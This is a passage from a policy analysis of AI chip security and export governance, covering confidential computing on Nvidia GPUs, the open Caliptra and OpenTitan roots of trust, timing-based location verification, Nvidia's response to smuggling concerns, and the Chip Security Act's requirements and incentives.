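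Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether the products do what the vendors promise within those limits. *Blueprint*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs much of the H100's design from intercepted messages between its parts, because Nvidia publishes only general descriptions. It also finds that Nvidia built the new protection around many older components so that customers' programs would run unchanged. Customers like this, but it makes the system more complicated and harder to inspect, and it gives attackers more places to try.

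### A mixed track record

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most sceptical assessment of chip security. Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and asked whether AI chips could help verify a treaty when the government that holds them wants to cheat. They concluded that the security features in current and next-generation chips would probably not be robust enough, but did not rule out that they could be.

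Their evidence includes the industry's record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high-level certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had secure boot failures. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. That number is hard to interpret because firms that search harder find more flaws, but it shows that flaws are common.

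Baker and colleagues also criticize how firms test their chips. Academics told them that hardware companies rarely pay leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. Nvidia could hire a laboratory or offer bounties without any new science, so firms seem to know what to do but lack a strong enough reason to do it.

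Chipmakers ought to have a strong reason to find flaws before production, because most hardware flaws are permanent once a chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even a $10 million reward for finding a fatal flaw before production would be small by comparison. But Nvidia would not necessarily have to replace the chips. If the flaw mattered only to a treaty inspector, most owners would keep using them, and the loss would fall on the countries that relied on the treaty.

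One expert told the researchers that it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. Fixing a flaw can also delay a launch, which is expensive for a firm that releases a new generation of chips every year or two.

One of their criticisms looks too strong. They write that leading AI chips lack a region used only for security, which many of their experts recommended, and that Nvidia relies on a processor with broader duties. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a separate processor on the H100, called SEC2, that appears to be for confidential computing and that alone can read the chip's identity key. It is hard to say whether SEC2 meets the experts' standard, because outsiders can't examine its firmware.

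### Why rivals shared a root of trust

An open design would allow that kind of examination, and competing firms have paid for two. In October 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a root of trust that any firm can build into its chips. They developed it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, and the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project that hosts the code. The first full version came out in 2024. A second version, announced later that year, added circuits for digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers.

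Caliptra is a small block inside a larger chip, such as a CPU or a GPU. It holds a secret unique to the device. At startup it takes a fingerprint of the firmware and combines it with the secret to produce the next key. Altered firmware has a different fingerprint and therefore gets a different key, so it cannot pass as the original. Caliptra can also require two signatures on its own firmware, one from the chip maker and one from the chip's owner. A cloud company can therefore refuse an update it has not approved.

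This last feature could be useful for governance. In most chips, only the maker approves the firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to transfer that power to an inspector, which would matter if the inspecting country did not trust the maker. But Google and Microsoft wanted control over their own machines, and requiring a foreign inspector's signature as well would take some of that control away.

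Google announced OpenTitan, the older project, in 2019 with lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge, and partners that included the chip maker Nuvoton, the storage company Western Digital and the university ETH Zurich. The project's first design was a separate security chip. In February 2025 Google announced that Nuvoton had begun producing it, with Chromebook laptops the first to use it. OpenTitan also defends against physical attacks. For example, it disguises some of its calculations so that they are harder to read from its power use, and it can erase secrets when its sensors raise an alarm.

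Competitors could share these costs because a root of trust does little to make one chip sell better than another. Customers choose a GPU for its speed and software, and expect the root of trust to work. Google and Microsoft also buy chips from several suppliers, and a common design lets them check every chip the same way instead of auditing a different secret design for each supplier. As buyers, they would benefit even if rival chip makers copied everything.

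In the model from the economic argument, suppose the research problem has k = $20 million and success would be worth $15 million to each of four firms. Each firm's gain is less than k, so a firm acting alone would spend nothing. As a consortium, the four would gain $60 million from success, and their best joint budget would be 20·ln(60/20), or $22.0 million. Each would pay $5.5 million for a 67% chance of success and come out $4.5 million ahead on average. The joint budget is still well below the $54.2 million that would be best for society if B were $300 million, because the consortium counts only its members' benefits.

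Open designs also attract free criticism. One expert told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does about 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes. This scrutiny should help buyers tell good security from bad.

But Caliptra and OpenTitan are weak evidence about whether firms will fund research that nobody yet knows how to do. Google had already built its own security chip, Titan, before it started OpenTitan, and the other founders of Caliptra also had working roots of trust. They were sharing the cost of engineering and checking a familiar component. Baker and colleagues describe the open problem as producing thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and on-chip tamper-proofing, then getting them adopted in leading AI chips. Caliptra deals mainly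 with secure boot, and the involvement of AMD and Nvidia makes adoption more likely. A chip with Caliptra can still be vulnerable to an owner who attacks another part of it.

### Missing demand or a hard problem?

Demand explains much of the difference between what Nvidia built and what it left out. Encryption between GPUs was difficult and expensive and required changes to several chips at once, but Nvidia delivered it within two generations because large models needed it. Nvidia had a good commercial reason to leave out protection against sophisticated physical attacks, since most buyers keep their GPUs in guarded buildings.

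The iPhone shows what a firm can do when it has to defend a device against its own user. In the early 2010s, users who wanted to install unapproved apps often broke the iPhone's secure boot. Apple kept improving it, and Baker and colleagues quote an assessment that publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. Apple wanted to control which apps its customers could install, and it had millions of attackers to learn from. AI chipmakers have not faced the same commercial pressure, and their customers have not tested the chips' security as much.

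However, the iPhone also took years, and an AI chip is harder to secure. OpenTitan's defences suit a small chip that uses little power. Applying similar measures to a whole GPU would leave less space and speed for the work that customers pay for. Sealing the GPU in a tamper-proof enclosure remains a research goal, and it raises the cooling and false-alarm problems that O'Gara and colleagues describe. A large order from a cloud company would not solve these problems quickly.

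The gap therefore seems to reflect both causes, in proportions that vary by measure. Outside testing and larger bug bounties need only a stronger incentive. Encrypting the memory inside the GPU package is probably an engineering problem, with known losses in speed and chip area, that Nvidia could take on if enough customers asked. The case for public money is strongest for enclosures that can survive months in an attacker's laboratory, because they need research as well as a stronger incentive.

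Sales of models that run in customers' own buildings could soon test this account. If developers start to demand protection against the hardware's owner and Nvidia adds sophisticated physical attacks to its threat model within a generation or two, the main obstacle was lack of demand. If developers demand this protection and Nvidia still can't provide it, the technical problem is harder than the industry's record with encryption suggests. Developers may also decide that contracts and inspections are good enough, in which case nobody in the market will pay for the protection that a treaty inspector would need.

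## Nvidia and location checks on exported AI chips

Customers wanted confidential computing, but checking which country a chip is in mostly helps the government that restricts exports. Nvidia's chips have had the main parts needed for such a check since the H100, but the company did not announce its first broad requirement for customers to use one until November 2026.

### How the timing works

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, explained the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer. It stops the timer when the chip's signed reply arrives, then checks the signature.

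Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The timer measures a round trip, so the server halves it:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server.

Suppose a Malaysian company buys the chip and the server is in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland. If the chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it can't be on the mainland. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Radio links are faster than fibre, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the signal could travel no more than 1,500 km each way in that time.

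One server can only place the chip somewhere inside a circle, but with several servers, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. GPS is more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside data centres, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them for about $200.

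### What the timing cannot show

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is in China, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A reply that takes 356 milliseconds could have come from 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

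Honest owners will therefore sometimes fail the check. After some trials with real connections, IAPS thought they might fail more than half the time under the strictest limit, which assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Servers closer to the chips would help, and IAPS suggests several for each region far from China and Russia, but about one for each major city or subregion in East Asia.

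Chips that are switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship don't reply to timing checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests using these checks as a first alert and following up on anything suspicious with a video call or a visit.

A chip can also pass the location check while a forbidden user is using it remotely. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip is still where it is supposed to be. And the check can't stop a diverted chip from working.

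A location check would still defeat some of the tricks smugglers have used. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (2026) describes a case in which smugglers allegedly used dummy servers to fool American inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. A dummy server has no private key, so it could not sign a reply to the check, and removing a real chip's label does not change its key.

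### What it costs

The 2024 IAPS paper gives the same cost estimate that Ansari cites, under $1 million over several years. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a much higher IAPS estimate, in which the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The estimate of under $1 million looks plausible only if the operator can use existing servers, as a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips did by renting computing from Google.

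Even the high estimate, $12.5 million, is small next to the trade in chips. It would buy about 417 H100s at $30,000 each. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities are investigating for possible smuggling, imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors into Malaysia in November 2025 alone. They were worth about $787 million, according to Bloomberg figures in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

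Other evidence suggests that the method is practical. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security. Google's task is easier than tracking exported chips, because it runs the data centres and has no reason to falsify their location. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips after their sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. In September 2026 CSET found that timing checks were the cheapest of the methods Congress was considering, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site.

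### What Nvidia said and did

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips. Around the same time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.

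Nvidia also told congressional staff in 2025 that it could not do what the bill required. According to Freedom Bunker's summary of a report by the news site Semafor, former staff members said the company had argued that tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to spoof. Its lobbyists also said that tracking would make the chips more vulnerable to hackers.

China also objected to the idea. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip popular with Chinese AI companies. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips.

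Nvidia replied on 5 August with a blog post in English and Chinese. The company denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, the Taipei Times (2025) reported, and asked American policymakers to drop such ideas, calling them a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors. It compared these ideas to the Clipper chip, a failed American encryption scheme from the 1990s. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* (2025).

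Four months later, it emerged that Nvidia had built a location check and shown it privately to outsiders. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) explains that the software measures communication delays between the chips and Nvidia's servers, and relies on the confidential computing functions in its GPUs. The check is part of Fleet Intelligence, a product that helps data centre operators monitor the health of their chips. Nvidia made the product generally available, at no charge, in May 2026.

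Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* notes that Nvidia's location-tracking software uses security functions present since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so Nvidia needed no new chip for it. Customers had to choose to install the software. That works for a company that wants to track its own equipment, but a smuggler can leave the software out.

Infobae reports that in early October 2026 Nvidia still described the known diversion of its chips as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Around the beginning of November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia would have to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026) explains that partners get preferential access to scarce chips, which gave these companies a strong reason to accept the condition.

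Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later. On the day he resigned, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical talks, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

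Foster's account is one side of an unrecorded conversation, but it fits the product Nvidia had already released. The admission he describes may not have been new, since the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says Nvidia had already called software location checks "technically feasible to develop".

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Its results would support audits by the US Commerce Department, and Nvidia would also visit customers after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026) reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is a small share of the total, since Baker and colleagues used a figure of four million for the H100 alone.

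The announcement gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for customers who do not comply. That same week, Huang admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

### Nvidia's reasons

Nvidia's best argument is that location checks could make foreign buyers distrust its chips. A buyer may worry that a chip that reports its location to an American company could also report other things, or later be disabled on American orders. The Chinese regulator reacted this way when location checks were still only a proposal. If other governments did the same, they might buy from Huawei instead. Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's when Transformer covered the dispute, but sales to buyers who distrust American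 chips could help Huawei fund better ones.

In a timing check, the chip signs a random number and reveals only its identity and rough distance, and its owner can always unplug it. As Transformer points out, such a check is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. A check that the owner knows about and installs also differs from the secret access that Reber's post attacked.

Still, Nvidia has reason to fear that location checks would lead to stronger controls. IAPS suggested that regulators could eventually slow down or disable chips that fail a check. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its operating licence before connecting. Buyers therefore can't be sure that a location check that is harmless today will remain so under future American law.

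The complaint about spoofing is also partly right, because an owner who steals a chip's private key can have another device respond in its place. But Nvidia had a working software version of tracking by the end of the same year, so the claim that tracking needed entirely new technology was wrong, or at best true only of a version that could withstand a determined attacker.

Outside China, location checks might help sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the reseller International Computer Concepts, has customers in Malaysia who now face more export paperwork. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if a promise to use the tool helped to get purchases approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". IAPS made a similar argument in 2024, suggesting that better checks could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries.

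### Why the check came late

A lack of research does not explain the delay. No scientific breakthrough came between Nvidia's claim that tracking was impossible and its decision to require it. The H100 already had the necessary keys and signing functions, outsiders had built prototypes, and the yearly cost was small for a company that can sell billions of dollars' worth of chips to a single customer.

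The externality described earlier explains the delay better, since most of the harm from smuggling falls on others. A location check could reveal sales that Nvidia would have to stop, and it could frighten foreign customers. Nvidia had little to gain from adding one until the US government pressured it.

Nvidia's other safeguards had the same weakness. It required buyers of its high-end servers to accept inspections, but GZERO Media reports that the company often left the inspections to local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell. After interviewing Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, in December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said that the company had "no real person in charge" of export compliance. Huang had said Teter was in charge, and Teter had said it was someone else, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview*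 (2026). Nvidia says it has a team that works to keep its technology from bad actors, and it has created the post of chief compliance officer.

The scandal over Huang probably sped up the change but can't explain all of it. Nvidia had built the software a year earlier, and Bloomberg reported the condition for South-East Asian partners several days before Huang resigned. The bill had also passed a House committee in March. Customers' needs contributed too, because companies that own thousands of GPUs find it useful to monitor their health. As with confidential computing, a product for owners provided most of what the governance feature needed.

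In the model of the research decision, Nvidia had more to gain from deploying the check once leaving it out began to threaten its export business. A research grant in 2025 would not have changed that gain. But Nvidia still decides which customers must use the tool and what happens to those who refuse, and strict enforcement could cost it sales. The incentive problem therefore affects how well the check works even after deployment.

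Research money could have helped more cheaply by funding a public demonstration of location checks on ordinary H100s. One former staff member told Semafor that a congressional committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. Others said the company counted on most staff lacking the technical knowledge to argue. A public demonstration costs little and gives officials evidence that doesn't depend on the manufacturer, but no chip firm has much reason to pay for it.

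### What a spoof-resistant version would need

The software version should catch careless smugglers and discourage companies that fear exposure. Location checks can withstand attacks by a government with a laboratory only if the chip has a private key that its owner can't extract. Nvidia's threat model leaves out this tamper resistance problem, which is the part that most clearly needs research.

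The timing also has to be protected from tampering. In Fleet Intelligence, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) describes it, software in the data centre collects the network delays, temperatures and other readings, and the chip signs them together using its built-in certificate. If an owner could change the delay before the chip signed it, the signature would still be valid. Having the landmark server measure the delay itself, as in the IAPS design, would be safer.

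The chip must also reply quickly, because each millisecond it spends preparing a signature adds 100 km to the maximum distance. An extra 100 km hardly matters in Kuala Lumpur, but Gdansk is about that far from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A dedicated signing circuit could shorten the delay but would take up space on the chip.

Landmark servers need protection too. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers moved a device's apparent location by about 700 km. Servers near a border give better measurements, but some may be within reach of the government that wants to cheat.

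An attacker can also delay replies to some servers more than others to make a chip appear somewhere else. In an experiment that IAPS cites, attackers shifted a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. This is a serious problem for a regulator who wants a chip's exact location, but less serious for one who only wants to know that the chip isn't in China, because a delay can never make a distant chip seem close to a server.

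Finally, someone has to keep a register of each chip's owner and approved location, and investigate when a chip stops replying. Without a register, a smuggler could claim that a chip had always been where its replies suggested. The register needs little research, but it needs an agency with enough staff to follow up on alerts. Avellar reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau already struggles with a small budget and outdated technology.

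## The Chip Security Act and export licences that reward secure chips

Nvidia started to require location checks when Congress was close to requiring them by law. The Chip Security Act would make some check against diversion a condition of exporting an advanced AI chip, which would create demand for a feature that few buyers ask for. The Act would address the deployment problem directly, but it would lead firms to pay for research only if they couldn't comply with the technology they already have.

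### Where the bill stands

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the final National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defence policy. House and Senate leaders had already approved its inclusion. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported the agreement on 4 December, citing people familiar with the talks. They said the bill had changed little, but Congress had not yet released the final text.

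The Chip Security Act has now survived a stage at which lobbyists often defeat such measures. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a campaign that got a different chip bill removed from the defence package. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House opposed the Chip Security Act too. But the scandal over Jensen Huang helped the bill's supporters, and by the end of November the House leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the final package (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

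The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but this one is contentious. The House approved its version by only 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and some Democratic senators want to use the final version to block funding for the war with Iran. Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a Senate vote on 3 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). He said the text might come out that weekend, with votes the following week. Government funding runs out on 11 December.

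Mark Dalton objects in the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that this route inhibits debate. That is hard to deny with so few days between the text and the vote, although members have had drafts since May 2025.

### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would add a complete text to the defence bill. Lawmakers circulated revised wording in November, so the final version may differ. The June text sets the following timetable for the Commerce Department.

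| Time after enactment | Step | Date if enacted on 15 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposed rule | September 2027 |
| One year | Final rule | December 2027 |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Assessments of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 to December 2031 |
| Up to two years after an assessment | Optional rule requiring stronger mechanisms | By December 2030, for the first assessment |

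The main duty has become looser over time. In August 2025, a version on file with the House Rules Committee (2025) required each chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export. A House committee's version from March 2026 required only a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip to a country of concern, such as China, and required this "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires the same mechanism, but only as far as is consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations, so the department would largely set the limits of its own obligation.

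The department could accept periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination. It could also accept an attestation, meaning a company's statement that it can account for all its chips, not a signed report from the chip itself. The company must be American or one that the department considers reliable, and it must keep secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Other options are ping-based checks, which use the same timing method as Nvidia's software, and any other mechanism that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

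The bill also covers some of the administration that location checks need. The department could keep a register of exported chips that lists each chip's location and current user. Its final rule could require companies to report failed checks or signs of tampering.

Under the June wording, the section must not be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The CAIS Action Fund describes the bill as explicitly forbidding backdoors, but the June wording is weaker because it does not forbid the department to require such features under other powers.

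The Act would also allow a waiver, under demanding conditions. The department would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to show that its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

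### Research duties without a budget

The first report to Congress must identify research that could make the mechanisms more robust, and incentives to promote it. From the second year, the department must also, where necessary, "identify and support research activities". The examples in the text are updated threat models, shared definitions for tracing chips through the supply chain, databases of existing assurance practices, and ways to exchange information without exposing trade secrets. This work could help firms coordinate, but none of it requires laboratory research on how to make a tamper-resistant enclosure that can handle a GPU's heat.

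Another provision requires the yearly assessments to examine methods that prevent tampering, including their effect on a chip's performance, and to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to defeat them at scale. Such an estimate would help with the lemons problem. To be credible, it would have to be based on attacks on real chips, which hardware companies rarely pay leading outside laboratories to carry out.

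The June text authorises no money for any of this. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the cost of the March version at $12 million through 2031. The whole sum would pay the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The department could support research from its existing budget, but its export control bureau is already short of money. The estimate leaves out what chip firms would spend on the mechanisms, because federal budget law does not treat a condition on an export licence as a mandate.

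### A rule that existing chips can meet

The first rule must rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. That is sensible, but it means the rule can't depend on unfinished research. Nvidia could probably meet much of it with Fleet Intelligence, and other firms could use audits or company attestations. Once a firm complies, the rule gives it no further reason to make its keys harder to extract.

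The later, stronger rule could give firms that reason if they expected it. Suppose a firm would gain $60 million from having a tamper-resistant design ready when the department required one, and the research problem has k = $20 million, as in the earlier model. If the firm thinks the chance of the requirement is one in four, its expected gain b is $15 million, which is less than k, so it spends nothing. If it thinks the chance is one in two, b is $30 million and it spends $8.1 million.

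Firms have reason to think the stronger rule is unlikely. It is optional and could arrive four years after enactment, when Nvidia will have released several new generations of chips. The language on physical changes also suggests that Congress does not want to force a hardware redesign. But that language covers only location mechanisms and is not a ban, so a determined commerce secretary might still require better protection for the keys.

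The penalties have a similar weakness, because they mostly punish a firm for not following the procedure. A firm would break the law by leaving out a required mechanism or failing to make a required report. But if it ran the approved check and a smuggler still got the chips to China, it might have complied fully. American banks, by contrast, reduced fraud because they lost money when their security failed.

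Widespread checks could still lead to research indirectly. Apple improved the iPhone's secure boot after years of attacks by its own users, and attacks by smugglers might lead to better location checks in the same way if enough chips depended on them. Some improvements might not need new chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key, which an owner with physical access might extract. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The method would have to work on many thousands of chips, and against owners who try to imitate a fingerprint, before a regulator could rely on it.

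### Industry's objections

In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, published on 3 March 2026, Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed "blanket mandates" for untested on-chip mechanisms. He also warned that rushing to require costly and unproven features could damage foreign trust in American chips.

Supporters reply that the bill does not prescribe a technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* notes that even an earlier version might have let firms use on-site inspections. The CAIS Action Fund adds that audits suit data centres with no internet connection, where a timing check can't work. This flexibility largely answers the complaint that the bill is infeasible, but it is bad for research because it lets firms comply without improving their chips.

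Industry groups wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement and standards laboratory, to test the methods before Congress required any of them. That would have been a modest form of public research, and independent tests could still be useful. But the need for testing is a less convincing reason to delay every requirement now that Nvidia offers a location check as a product.

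*Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, compares the available tracking methods. The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise). Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods based on network connections all fell short on security, and some had other faults too. The researchers recommend that the Commerce Department initially accept any method that meets the criteria.

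They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks, probably because inspectors have to travel to every site, while a server can check thousands of chips remotely. This result supports Avellar's suggestion of timing checks first and visits second. It does not show how much smuggling either method would prevent, and Feldgoise says that nobody can know exactly how much the added cost would deter smugglers.

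The audits in the bill could be weaker than the inspections CSET had in mind. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this word does not require random or short-notice visits. A smuggler who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. The shell company in Malaysia prepared for inspectors by installing 2,400 chips to fool them. The June text of the bill still uses the word "periodic".

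The Act's effect on foreign trust is harder to assess. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, predicts that Chinese firms would market their products as "tracking-free". He also objects that the March draft raised the possibility of checking what work a chip was doing. The June text does not mention such checks, although it requires the department to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use". The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* predicts instead that checks revealing only a chip's location could support "trusted trade" with American partners.

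There is some evidence for both views. China's internet regulator treated even the proposal as a security threat, while a reseller with customers in Malaysia was ready to adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped get purchases approved. If Flynn is right, the waiver may come too late, because the department could use it only after foreign chips had reached a sufficient volume. By then some buyers would have invested in Huawei's hardware and software and might not come back.

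The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could make chips less secure. Any new software can have flaws, but a check that reuses a chip's existing signing functions adds much less risk than a remote off-switch would. The proposed register may be the bigger risk, because a list of the location and user of every exported AI chip would be valuable to spies and thieves, and better chip security would not protect it.

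Flynn would prefer to give the export control bureau more money and staff. The bureau needs both, but with location checks, its investigators would also know where to look. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $13.5 billion. Senator Cotton, the bill's Senate sponsor, conceded in a March letter that no tool is foolproof but argued that enforcement needed more modern methods.

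### Paying for better security with easier exports

A conditional export licence rewards a firm for making a chip more secure. The Commerce Department raised the idea when it tightened its chip rules in October 2023. It asked for comments on technical features that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful AI models, and on exempting chips with those features. In their 2024 CNAS paper on the AI chip supply chain, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri proposed easier licensing for chips with approved security features.

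Such licences could do more for research than the first rule under the Chip Security Act if stronger features earn better terms. In the earlier example, an export incentive worth $60 million led the firm to pay for research as well as deployment. An incentive would do the same for tamper resistance only if a tamper-resistant chip earned a much better licence than a chip with a software check. If both chips get the same licence, the firm has no reason to do the research.

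The June text allows for this. The department's first report must include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms, and later reports must do the same for chips with stronger mechanisms. But the bill does not guarantee easier licences, so a firm can't count on them when it sets its budget.

NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which six companies predicted that the bill would bring faster export approvals and access to new markets. These companies specialise in tracking, so they would gain from the requirement even if chip makers did not.

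The size of the reward depends on which markets a licence can open. China would be the most valuable, but another bill in the same defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues say the version that circulated in November would ban them permanently. Easier licences would therefore matter most in places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that in November the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on shipments to those countries, which makes an exemption from them more valuable.

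Officials would also need a way to tell strong security features from weak ones. If they relied on the manufacturer's description, firms could earn the reward with cheap protection that a laboratory would soon defeat. The licensing scheme would need independent tests by a laboratory that answers to the government, to avoid the problem Anderson found with vendors who choose their own testers. Public research money would be well suited to paying for these tests, which would cost much less than developing the chip.

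A firm must also believe that it can't get the same licence by lobbying. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Lobbying can be cheap compared with chip development. Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia spent $5 million fighting the bill that Congress dropped in 2025. The AI Overwatch Act could make conditional licences more credible by giving Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. A firm that invested in a secure chip would then run less risk of seeing its rivals get the same access without one.

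## Two earlier US programmes: the Clipper chip and DARPA's SSITH

In 1993 the US government offered easier exports in return for adopting the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the police decrypt them. The chip sold poorly and was defunct by 1996. In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, started a programme called System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH). DARPA paid researchers to protect processors from hackers but did not require chip firms to use the results.

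### How Clipper worked

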